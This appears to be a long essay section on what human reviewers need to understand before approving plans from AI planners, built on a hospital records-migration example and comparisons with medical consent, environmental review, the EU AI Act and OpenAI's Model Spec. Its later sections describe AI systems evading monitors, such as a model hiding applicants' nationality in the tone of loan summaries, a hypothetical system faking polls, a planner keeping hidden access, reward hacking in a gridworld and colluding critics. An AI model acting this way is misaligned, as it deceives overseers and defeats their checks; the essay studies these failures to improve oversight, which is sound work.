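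For each feature of the plan that worries her, she can ask for the closest plan without it. Asking this would show her that closing the account on day 9 costs almost nothing. If the planner replies that the alternative is far more expensive, she has learned what the feature is for and how much it is worth. She can also ask someone independent of the planner, such as the hospital's own technicians, whether there is a cheaper way to do without it.

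The reviewer can't know what is wrong with plans that neither she nor the planner has thought of, but she can learn how the planner searched. If it rejected every plan that took longer than 12 days, she can ask where that limit came from, and the answer may explain hundreds of rejections. If it wrote Plan A first and then wrote Plan B to have something to compare it with, she knows she can learn very little from the list.

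A colleague could test her by asking her to name a plan that isn't on the planner's list and explain why Plan A is better. If she suggests Plan A with the account closed on day 9, she won't be able to say why the original is better, and neither of them should sign until the planner can.

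## What existing approval rules ask reviewers to understand

Doctors, researchers and government agencies had to explain their proposals long before anyone asked an AI system for a plan. The rules they follow cover different kinds of understanding and vary in strictness. Some require an explanation that the person deciding can follow, while others require only that the explanation be written down.

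### Consent to medical treatment

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire, Scotland. She had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders can't pass through the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, didn't tell her about this risk or discuss a caesarean section. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

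British law had largely let medical opinion decide which risks a doctor should mention. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court rejected that approach. Even if the likelihood of a complication is a medical question, a patient's willingness to risk it isn't, because that depends on what she values. Doctors must therefore take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of any treatment they recommend, and about "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments".

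A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The court held that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages". It cited an Australian case in which the patient was already blind in one eye, so a risk of blindness in the other mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

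The judgment therefore covers predicted consequences and rejected alternatives. It also covers part of the rationale, because the doctor should explain "why she considers that one of the available treatment options is medically preferable". It doesn't require the patient to know the steps of an operation in any detail, and the court warned against "bombarding the patient with technical information".

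Dr McLellan explained her reasons only in court, where she testified that she didn't usually tell diabetic women about shoulder dystocia, because most would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. A patient who heard only her recommendation couldn't have known this. The Supreme Court concluded that Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean if she had known about the risk.

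Under the earlier law, a patient could get more information by asking. The court found this unsatisfactory because the patients who know least need the information most, and they don't know what to ask. The hospital's reviewer is in the same position with Plan A. She can ask for a version that closes the maintenance account on day 9, but only if she notices that the account stays open. A planner that followed the Montgomery standard would have to tell her that the account stays open, because a reasonable reviewer would care about permanent access to patients' records. It would also have to mention the version with a closing date, because that is a reasonable variant.

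The court also considered the objections that some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear everything that could go wrong, and that consultations are short. The judges replied that a patient may decline to discuss the risks, and that a legal duty makes hurried doctors stop and talk. Letting a patient decline is easy to justify because she is the one who will suffer if the treatment goes wrong. Declining is harder to justify for the hospital's reviewer, who would be doing so on behalf of thousands of patients.

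The aim of the conversation is that the patient understands, and the doctor can't meet the duty by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". But the law requires only reasonable care, a limit that matters for a legibility rule. If the doctor explains the options clearly and the patient nods without following, he has probably done what the law requires.

### What trial participants understand

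Clinical trial participants must receive even more information. *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* lists the essentials as the trial's purpose, data collection methods, risks and benefits, and the freedom to withdraw. US federal rules also require researchers to describe the procedures, identify any that are experimental, and disclose "appropriate alternative procedures or courses of treatment". This comes close to requiring all four kinds of understanding, leaving out only the researchers' own reasons.

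Researchers have often tested how much of this information participants understand. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies published by October 2013, covering 135 groups of participants. The table gives its estimates, with the range in which the true figure probably lies. The last column gives the kind of understanding each component comes closest to.

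| Component | Participants who understood it | 95% confidence interval | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% | None (a right) |
| That they were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% | Steps |
| That taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% | None (a right) |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% | Predicted consequences |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% | Rationale |
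| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% | Predicted consequences |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% | None (a right) |
| Alternative treatment after withdrawing | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% | Rejected alternatives |
| That the trial compared treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% | Steps |
| That the treatment might not work | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% | Predicted consequences |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% | Predicted consequences |
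| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% | Steps and their purpose |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% | Steps and their purpose |

If the top and bottom figures described a single group of people, at least 23.7% of them (75.8 − 52.1) would know that they could leave the trial but not understand randomisation. This is evidence that people can understand one part of an explanation without another, but it is imperfect because different studies measured different components and their results varied widely. Many of the ranges also overlap, so the table doesn't establish, for example, that participants understand a study's purpose better than its risks.

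Randomisation is the clearest example of a step that people can know about without understanding its purpose. The study of information leaflets reports that people often compare it, correctly, to picking names out of a hat, but few fully understand why trials do it. Random allocation makes the groups alike on average, so if one group does better, the treatment is probably the cause. A participant who knows that allocation is random but not why may still assume that a doctor picked the best treatment for her.

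The figures also depend on how the researchers asked. Participants did better on questions about the study's purpose, and were more likely to name a risk, when they could choose from a list of answers than when they answered in their own words. Nguyen and colleagues think the lists may have led researchers to overestimate understanding. Participants could have recognized an explanation they had heard without grasping it. *The reality of informed consent*, a later review, adds that all but one of the questionnaires in its studies tested what people could remember. The share of participants who knew that participation was voluntary was 53.6% in one study and 96% in another. In a third, on a malaria vaccine in Mali, it was 85% among urban participants and 21% among rural ones.

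Nguyen and colleagues found no improvement in trial participants' understanding over 30 years, despite researchers' many attempts to improve consent. They suggest several explanations, including that trials became more complicated and that their analysis couldn't detect a modest improvement. They also cite research in which clearer forms and longer conversations helped people understand, but multimedia presentations didn't.

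Nearly half of the trial volunteers couldn't name a single risk, even though they were deciding about their own bodies and had a form written for them to understand. Volunteers aren't hospital managers, and many of them were ill. Critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. Even so, a legibility rule that relies on a good written explanation would probably leave many reviewers unable to name a risk too.

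### Environmental review in the United States

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, whether that action is the agency's own project or a permit for somebody else's. NEPA is the clearest example of a rule about alternatives. The 1978 regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, called the comparison of alternatives the heart of the statement.

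Congress amended the act in 2023, and it remains in force. According to the Federal Register's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), the statement must cover the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of the action, the harms that the agency can't avoid, and "a reasonable range of alternatives". These include taking no action, and the agency must analyse any environmental harm that inaction would cause. A similar rule for the hospital would require the planner to say what happens if the records stay where they are, which it hasn't done.

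The CEQ regulations that explained how to meet these requirements are no longer in effect. After an executive order in January 2025, CEQ removed them through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and many agencies have narrowed them, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*. The Department of the Interior rescinded more than 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* explains that the department no longer requires an analysis of direct, indirect and cumulative impacts and has moved its policies into a handbook.

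In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also narrowed the consequences that an agency has to study. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The court held that the agency approving the railway didn't have to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining that might follow. As with Anscombe's man at the pump, whoever decides where an action ends also decides which of its effects are left out of the review.

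The alternatives depend on a similar choice, because the agency has to consider only those that are feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. Suppose a city wants federal money for a bridge. If it describes the purpose as "carry four lanes of traffic across the river", the alternatives will be other bridges and perhaps a road tunnel. If the purpose is "get commuters to the other side", a ferry or a railway would also qualify. The hospital's planner could narrow its list the same way, by defining its goal as completing the move itself by day 9 using its own account.

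The 2023 amendments also limit most statements to 150 pages, which makes them easier to read. They let the company behind a project prepare the statement under the agency's supervision. A company that does so chooses how to describe the project's purpose and which alternatives go on the first list, so the quality of the review depends heavily on how closely the agency supervises.

NEPA doesn't mandate "particular results or substantive outcomes" (Federal Register, 2026), so an agency that has described a less harmful alternative can still reject it. The act also doesn't test whether the official who signs the statement has understood it. The Harvard programme reports that the process has still often changed agencies' decisions by providing information about a project's design and its alternatives. Because the statement is public, an alternative described in it is harder to ignore, even if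 the official only skims the document.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some that police and employers use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that provides such a system must enable its overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor its operation. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points to another requirement, that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

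These requirements concern the system, and a reviewer can understand a system without understanding its plans. Suppose the hospital's reviewer has read the planner's documentation and knows that it forecasts costs well and rare failures badly. She has reason to distrust the forecast 2% chance of a long outage, but she can't learn from the documentation that step 2 gives the planner access to the records with no end date. Another reviewer might find the missing end date by reading Plan A closely and still know nothing about the planner's track record.

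Knowing a system's limits is most useful for deciding when to defer to it, and less useful for deciding which recommendations to check, as the students who worked with the Recommender had to do. Article 14 requires more than a general figure, because the overseer must be able to interpret the output she receives. But it doesn't require the system to give reasons for a proposal or show what else it considered.

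Article 14 does require approval before action in one case. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. These reviewers have to confirm a single fact, that the system has identified the right person, but no single fact settles whether to approve a plan.

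Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, July 2026). A program that plans the transfer of patient records probably doesn't count as high-risk anyway.

### Agreed scope in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents, on the scope of their autonomy and their side effects. The wording below comes from the *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* mention only minor edits that could affect these passages.

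An agent should act only within a "mutually understood scope of autonomy", which settles three things:

- which sub-goals the agent may pursue;
- which side effects are acceptable, including the time and money it spends and the data or access it needs;
- when it must stop and ask.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an agent to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent says it will book flights from San Francisco, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf and local transport, spend at most $4,000 from the user's saved travel account, and finish within 24 hours. It also says it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether to go ahead.

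This gives the user an outline of the steps and a limit on the cost. The sub-goals also give some of the rationale, since they show what many of the actions are for. But the agent doesn't have to estimate how likely anything is to go wrong or describe the options it rejected. The example contains no comparison of hotels, because the agent hasn't chosen one yet. The user approves a set of limits on a plan, and the agent completes the plan afterwards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, confirms that agents should fill in details autonomously while controlling their side effects.

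Limits like these would have helped at the hospital. One of the side effects OpenAI lists is "Expanding permissions to systems or data", which is exactly what step 2 does. The Model Spec also requires every scope to include a time after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope, so an agent that followed it would have to tell the reviewer when it planned to stop. This wouldn't necessarily close the maintenance account, which somebody else could still use, but it would draw attention to the missing date. OpenAI also suggests that agents back up data before an irreversible step, and Plan A mentions no backup before it deletes the old copy.

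Another example comes closer to explaining an alternative. A user tells an agent to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The agent replies that both would be hard to undo, and offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead so the user can recover them. The user learns what is wrong with the original plan and what a safer one would look like, though the Model Spec doesn't require such a comparison every time.

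The Model Spec deals with the planner's own reasons in a separate section, which prohibits models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating data, credentials or other resources. If a model obeys, its reasons are acceptable and the user doesn't need to examine them. But the user has to trust that the model obeys, and training may not produce a model that does.

OpenAI also warns against asking too often. If an agent asks users to confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of approving everything, a problem much like the approval fatigue researchers have described. This is a good argument for approving a scope once, but that one request then has to include everything the user would want to know.

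### What agents show before they act

Not all coding agents show the user a plan. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has selected an "auto-apply code" option and asks an assistant to fix a memory leak. The assistant changes the code in the user's editor and then explains what it changed. The user agreed to this in advance by choosing the setting, so they can understand the change only after it is made.

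In 2025 Anthropic added a plan mode to its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent reads the project without changing anything, writes a plan, and waits for the user to accept it or send it back. A user who accepts can also let the agent make its edits without asking again. The plan is ordinary text that usually covers the changes the agent intends to make. The user learns the reasons, risks or alternatives only if the agent includes them or the user asks.

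A product can also show a plan without waiting for approval. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5.4 Thinking, launched in March 2026, can show its plan upfront so that users can redirect it while it works. Users who read the plan quickly can correct it, but the work continues whether or not they have read it. This is harmless when the model is writing an answer, but it would be a poor arrangement for a plan whose last step deletes a hospital's old records.

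Purchases have stricter controls. OpenAI's *Release notes* for November 2026 describe ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for things for a user. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The scan proves who approved the purchase, but not that they know why the agent picked that shop or whether the same items were cheaper elsewhere.

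### The rules side by side

None of these rules requires the person approving a proposal to learn what actually led the planner to make it, so "rationale" in the table means purposes and justifications.

| Rule or practice | Steps | Rationale | Predicted consequences | Rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to treatment (UK) | Little detail | Why the doctor prefers the recommended option | "any material risks", and benefits | "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments" |
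| Consent to a trial (US) | Procedures, including which are experimental | Purpose of the research | Foreseeable risks and benefits | Other treatments that might help |
| Environmental review (US) | The proposed action | Its purpose and need | "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" | "a reasonable range", including no action |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Not required | Not required | Only the system's general limitations | Not required |
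| Agreed scope (OpenAI) | In outline | Sub-goals | Acceptable side effects, without probabilities | Not required |
| Plan mode (Claude Code, 2025) | Intended changes | If the agent includes it | If the agent includes them | If the agent includes them |
| Agent purchases (ChatGPT Wallet) | Merchant, items and card | Not shown | Total price | Not shown |

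## Which kinds of understanding safety requires

A legibility rule for AI planners could follow the existing rules and leave out the planner's own reasons. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. A reviewer can't foresee every consequence of a plan from a more capable planner.
2. If the planner prefers some plans for features the reviewer doesn't see, the harms she misses won't be random.
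3. The planner's reasons are evidence of what those harms are.

If all three are true, a rule that ignores the planner's reasons will tend to fail on the worst plans.

The same argument applies to people. Suppose a financial adviser writes an investment plan for a retired teacher. She reads it carefully and finds nothing wrong, but she has probably missed something because he knows far more about investments than she does. If she learned that he earns a commission on three of the funds, she would reread the pages about fees.

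### What a reviewer can foresee

Yudkowsky thinks people can't check the plans that matter most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considers pivotal acts, his term for actions drastic enough to protect the world from dangerous AI systems. He argues that if people can't already perform such an act, an AI system that plans one must be using facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan will do. He adds that they couldn't be sure of doing so even with a plan from another person who was as clever as they are and trying to fool them.

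He compares the situation to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were completely accurate, they wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because that depends on physical laws nobody knew then. A good craftsman might learn every step of building one without knowing why the steps work or what the machine will do.

Paul Christiano, one of the three people behind the diamond problem, replied to the essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calling Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost any field of research and development. For example, a chemist may need years to find a compound that kills a particular bacterium, while a colleague can confirm in a day or two that it works.

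But the colleague has confirmed only what everyone was looking for. Finding out whether the compound damages patients' kidneys after ten years would take much longer, and someone would first have to think to check the kidneys. Christiano accepts difficulties of this kind. He notes that an AI system could tamper with sensors in ways people wouldn't recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time, and that some bad actions have no consequences people could recognise for many years.

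*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two as representing opposite sides of a continuing debate. The first premise doesn't depend on who is right, because it is only that the reviewer will miss something, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Washington's water officials missed the lead problem in a plan that people had written and that everyone involved could follow. Christiano's point does matter for how much a reviewer will miss, because one who knows what to look for can probably check a plan she could never have written.

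### Gaps that are not random

Suppose one in 100 of the plans a planner might write would do serious harm, and the reviewer recognises the harm in 95% of those. She approves all the rest. If the planner chooses among them without regard to harm, about one in 2,000 of the plans she approves will be harmful (0.0005 / 0.9905).

Now suppose that the planner wants whatever makes those plans harmful, and knows what she checks. It will write one of the 5% that she doesn't recognise, so every plan she approves could be harmful, even though her reviewing skill is the same in both cases. If the hospital tested her on plans with ordinary mistakes, it would measure how often she catches those mistakes, but not how she would do against such a planner.

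A planner doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen. Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar effect in another of their MONA experiments, without asking the model to deceive anyone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote invented loan applications to remove each applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. A second model read the whole rewritten text, and the training process penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

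Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide its use of nationality from the monitor. The model scored higher than is possible without that information, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, so its decisions must have depended on nationality.

The model conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the model wrote that she had little money left over and recommended careful consideration. A person could understand every sentence in either summary and see nothing about nationality.

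The monitor may not have taught the model to hide anything. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so training rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still didn't mention it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. But the information ended up where the monitor couldn't see it, because training rewarded anything that helped the model make the right decision.

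A planner might also hide things because it thinks it knows best. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical AI system that helps to design a new city and wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout. The system knows that most people wouldn't like this but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it invents polls that show public support and hides the complaints it receives.

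The second premise is conditional, so its importance depends on how often planners prefer plans because of features their reviewers don't see. The DeepMind paper's main concern is systems that pursue harmful long-term goals and deceive people about them. In April 2025 it rated the least certain part of the path to such a system somewhere between "very unlikely" and "plausible", and reported no observed case of a model acquiring long-term goals in this way. The loan model didn't need a long-term goal, because its training rewarded something its monitor couldn't see. Rewards of this kind are probably much more common than long-term goals acquired in training.

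### What a planner's reasons reveal

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls its demanding version of the third premise informed oversight. It counts an AI system as misaligned when the system causes harm for internal reasons its designers wouldn't endorse. To rule out misalignment, an overseer would need to know everything the system knew when it produced an output, and be right whenever she endorsed one. That knowledge includes what the system can't put into words, much as a person may have biases they aren't aware of.

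An overseer could ask a planner for the main side effects of its plan. An honest planner would tell her, while a dishonest one would have to decide to hide them. That decision would be present in its internal processing, where someone might in principle find it.

The paper acknowledges that informed oversight can't reveal harms the planner doesn't know about. A planner might design a new material without realising that it is dangerously destructive. Knowing a planner's reasons therefore helps a reviewer only with consequences that the planner foresaw, or that training had in effect taught it to produce.

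The help is considerable for those consequences. Suppose the hospital tells the planner that staff can repair records just as quickly, and the planner still asks for write access in nearly every run. The reviewer will want an end date for the maintenance account, but she also has a reason to suspect the rest of the plan. She might ask whether the copying software keeps its own login, or who holds the passwords to the new site. If the missing end date had been an oversight, adding it would be enough.

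The reviewer usually has only the reasons the planner gives, and models often leave out what influenced them. Some influences may also be impossible to state. A planner could have learned from thousands of examples that a certain schedule works, even if there is no short explanation of why. The third premise is well supported when somebody has tested the reasons, but poorly supported when the reviewer has only read them.

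### A good plan from a bad planner

One objection is that a plan's quality does not depend on its author's motive. If Plan A moves the records safely, the planner's motive makes no difference to the patients. A rule that rejected the plan because of that motive would deprive them of a safe move.

The same could be said of a used car. One owner sells because he is moving abroad, and another sells an identical-looking car because he has heard the gearbox starting to fail. The motive doesn't change the gearbox, but a buyer who learned the second owner's motive would have the gearbox inspected. She wouldn't need to know the motive if a mechanic had already taken the car apart. So the objection is correct about plans the reviewer knows completely, but by the first premise she doesn't know Plan A completely.

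A car's previous owner also has no control over what happens after the sale, whereas the hospital's planner would carry out the repairs and decide how to resolve each mismatch, which Plan A doesn't specify. The planner's reasons matter less if somebody else carries out the plan from complete written instructions. Drexler's open agency has different agents execute a plan for much the same purpose, though this works only to the extent that the instructions settle every important decision in advance.

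### Open proposals and closed processes

Drexler argues that people need to be able to interpret proposals, but that understanding the processes that develop them is less important. He would accept models that generate plans and test them against predictions while exchanging messages nobody can read. Human engineers already use specialised software because they find ordinary language insufficient for design. Other AI systems might be able to translate the messages, but he thinks relying on this would be unwise. He thinks plans are different because they have to end in concrete actions.

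This is how people treat most experts. People don't ask to read a bridge engineer's thoughts, because other engineers can check her drawings and calculations. One reader of Drexler's post replied that a written plan isn't enough, whatever system produced it, and that people should also examine what was happening inside the model while it wrote the plan, to look for evidence that the plan is deceptive.

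A reviewer can investigate a planner's reasons without reading its internal processes. The hospital does this when it changes the request and checks whether the plan changes. Drexler could accept such a test and keep his claim about processes, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The reader's suggestion is harder to follow at present, because the tools that translate internal states into words rarely reveal the link between a feature of the prompt and the behaviour it causes.

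Drexler's position depends heavily on the critics, whose job is to find what the reviewer would miss. The evidence for AI critics is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds errors in AI output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If the same happened at the hospital, the reviewer would add nothing to the critic's judgement.

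Other researchers have tried debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews the experiments. Many used a reading task in which the debaters could see a text and the judge could see only short quotations. In two studies, debate between humans didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later one, it did when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. When the judge was a weaker language model and the debaters had no private information, debate wasn't significantly better than asking the judge directly. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so convoluted that an honest opponent can't find the false step. All these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current critics may do better than the results suggest.

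Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about using AI systems as critics. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to cooperate against the people who set them to check one another. For example, a planner could hide something in its design that would benefit any checker that let the design through. Christiano replies that developers don't have to rely on what the critics want, because they can train many systems and keep the ones that raise compelling objections to other systems' proposals. This seems right for objections that people can confirm once raised, but it helps less with flaws that nobody could confirm, because training can't select for finding them.

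A good critic would find the missing end date in Plan A, and the reviewer could confirm it in seconds. But a critic that saw only the plan couldn't know that the planner intended to resolve a mismatch by deleting an allergy. Critics can therefore replace some of what a reviewer would learn from the planner's reasons, but only where the harm is visible in the material the critics receive.

### Reasons that nobody can check

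A more practical objection is that requiring reasons could make reviewers worse at their job. If the hospital can't verify the planner's reasons, requiring them only adds a persuasive document. In the hiring experiment, people who read an AI system's reasoning made less use of information that only they had. A reviewer who would have been suspicious of a bare list of steps might be less so after reading two pages about why fast repairs matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that asking AI systems to explain each output in terms people understand might produce "convincing, but bad-faith explanations".

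This is a good objection to a rule that accepts a written rationale as proof. Such a rule might well be less safe than one that ignored the planner's reasons, because reviewers would wrongly believe they had checked them. A rule could instead require the hospital to test the planner's reasons by changing the request.

If nobody can test the planner's reasons, the reviewer can record them as unknown and decide what she would allow a planner she distrusted to do. She might let hospital staff hold the account and have the planner send them each proposed repair. This would slow the move, but she wouldn't be relying on a motive she couldn't establish.

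### Approving what an overseer can predict

MONA is intended to prevent training from giving the planner reasons that an overseer couldn't see, rather than to discover the planner's reasons. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Ordinary reinforcement learning can lead an agent to strategies outside that area, and MONA is meant to keep it inside.

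The kind of understanding that safety requires depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. The researchers describe several ways to decide, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides whether an action deserves approval | What she has to understand | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself after the action | The rest of the plan, well enough to complete it | She rejects anything she couldn't do herself |
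| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Why the action helps | She can misjudge it |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Whether to trust the predictor | It may predict a high score without telling her that the agent got it by cheating |
| She finishes the task herself in a simulation and uses her score | How to do the task | The agent can nudge her into completing a cheat without realising it |
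| She lets the agent finish in a simulation and uses its score | Only how to read the score | Most of the safety benefit disappears |
| She lets the agent finish in the real world and uses its score | Only how to read the score | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing one. Christiano makes the same point in arguing against Yudkowsky. The overseer needs to understand an action's purpose and predict its consequences, but she doesn't need to be able to complete the plan or know the agent's own reasons.

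The reviewer has to base her approval on what she predicts will happen, not on what actually happened, because approval that rewards good results also rewards any hidden method that produced them. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the copy to make better decisions.

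Besides ruling out strategies like Move 37, MONA may leave an agent less capable in general. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to measure this using one of the original MONA tasks, in which an agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes into the hole.

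| | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from a trained model, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The original researchers released the data behind the results for ordinary reinforcement learning and perfect approval. Perfect approval isn't realistic for a plan like the hospital's, because it requires an overseer who already knows how good every action is. Heath therefore trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The resulting agent never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful.

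The 11.9% probably exaggerates how much capability is lost. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, as his run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The original researchers also found that an agent could still do well in this task when its overseer's foresight was quite inaccurate, if they let the agent plan a few steps further ahead. The experiments don't show how much capability a planner for something like a hospital move would lose.

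MONA also gives little protection when a reviewer approves a whole plan at once. It removes the incentive to set up a reward several steps ahead, but an agent can still learn to take a single action that looks better than it is. Writing a plan is a single action, so an agent trained on reviewers' approval of finished plans could learn to write plans that look better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and that no step can do unacceptable damage. They add that letting an agent argue for its action before the overseer decides can make this kind of cheating more likely.

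The hospital could apply their advice by approving the move in stages. The reviewer would approve the copying, look at the result and then decide on the access. She would no longer have to predict the whole move, although she might miss how the steps combine.

### Four versions of Plan A

The effect of a legibility rule depends on what is wrong with the plan. Suppose that the planner could propose any of four versions of Plan A:

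- **Sound.** Staff close the maintenance account on day 9, the 2% forecast is accurate, and there is no better plan.
- **Access kept on purpose.** The plan has no end date for the account because the planner wants lasting access. It gives repairs as the reason for step 2.
- **Honest error.** Staff close the account on day 9, but the chance of a long outage is really 20%. The planner based its forecast on hospitals with small text records, and this group has millions of scanned images, which take much longer to copy.
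- **Better plan left out.** Staff close the account on day 9 and the forecast is accurate. But technicians from a neighbouring hospital could do the repairs by the same day for $1.15m, with no AI system able to change the records. The planner never considered them because it looked only at the group's own staff.

The table assumes that the reviewer has the understanding each rule requires and that she tests the planner's reasons as well as reading them.

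| Rule | Sound | Access kept on purpose | Honest error | Better plan left out | Useful plans it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | Approved | Approved, unless she asks about the missing date | Approved | Approved | Very few, as almost any plan can list its steps |
| Steps and consequences | Approved | Caught if she looks beyond day 23, but she may think it is an oversight | Caught if she checks the basis for the 2% | Approved | Plans with no reliable forecast, such as the first use of a new method |
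| Steps, consequences and rationale | Approved | Caught, with a warning about the rest of the plan | Caught if she checks the basis for the 2% | Approved, unless she asks how the planner searched | Also plans that work for reasons nobody can explain, and plans from planners nobody can test |
| All four kinds | Approved, but later | Caught, with a warning about the rest of the plan | Caught if she checks the basis for the 2% | Caught if she asks for a plan without the planner's access | Also urgent plans, when there is no time to compare |

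The reviewer can catch the open access without knowing the planner's motive. She might notice it in the steps, or see that the access has no purpose after day 9. This weakens the argument that a rule must cover the planner's own reasons, at least when the planner's preference is visible in the plan.

A more careful planner would include an end date for the maintenance account and keep another way in, such as a separate login for the copying software. Every step would look ordinary and have a purpose, and the forecast could be accurate. The reviewer would have no particular reason to ask for an audit of every login, but a test showing that the planner wants access even when it has no use for it would give her one. The argument is mainly about this case, and only rules that cover the planner's own reasons help with it.

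Knowing the planner's reasons does not help the reviewer catch the honest error. The planner believes its forecast, and tests would show that it asked for write access because of the repairs. The reviewer might even trust the 2% more after finding that the planner's reasons were good. To catch the error, she has to ask where the number came from, and somebody has to know about the scanned images. An organisation that reviewed only motives would miss it, so a rule that covers reasons must still require reviewers to check consequences.

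Knowing the planner's motives also wouldn't help the reviewer find out about the neighbouring technicians, because the planner had no motive for leaving them out. She would find them only by asking for alternatives or asking someone independent. If she doesn't ask, the hospital overpays by $50,000 and gives the planner at most nine days of access, which is unfortunate but much less serious than a 20% chance of a long outage.

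The stricter rules block more plans, which can also do harm. If the old data centre were likely to fail within the week, a rule that required the reviewer to compare alternatives could leave the records on failing equipment. Rejecting a brilliant plan that nobody can explain would harm the hospital less than carrying out a disastrous one, but this might not hold if a dying patient needed a new treatment.

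### When less is enough

An extra check is worth making when it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Let p be the chance that the plan has the hidden flaw, d the chance that the check detects it, L the loss it would cause, and c the cost of the check, including the value of any good plans it blocks. The check is worth making if:

p × d × L > c

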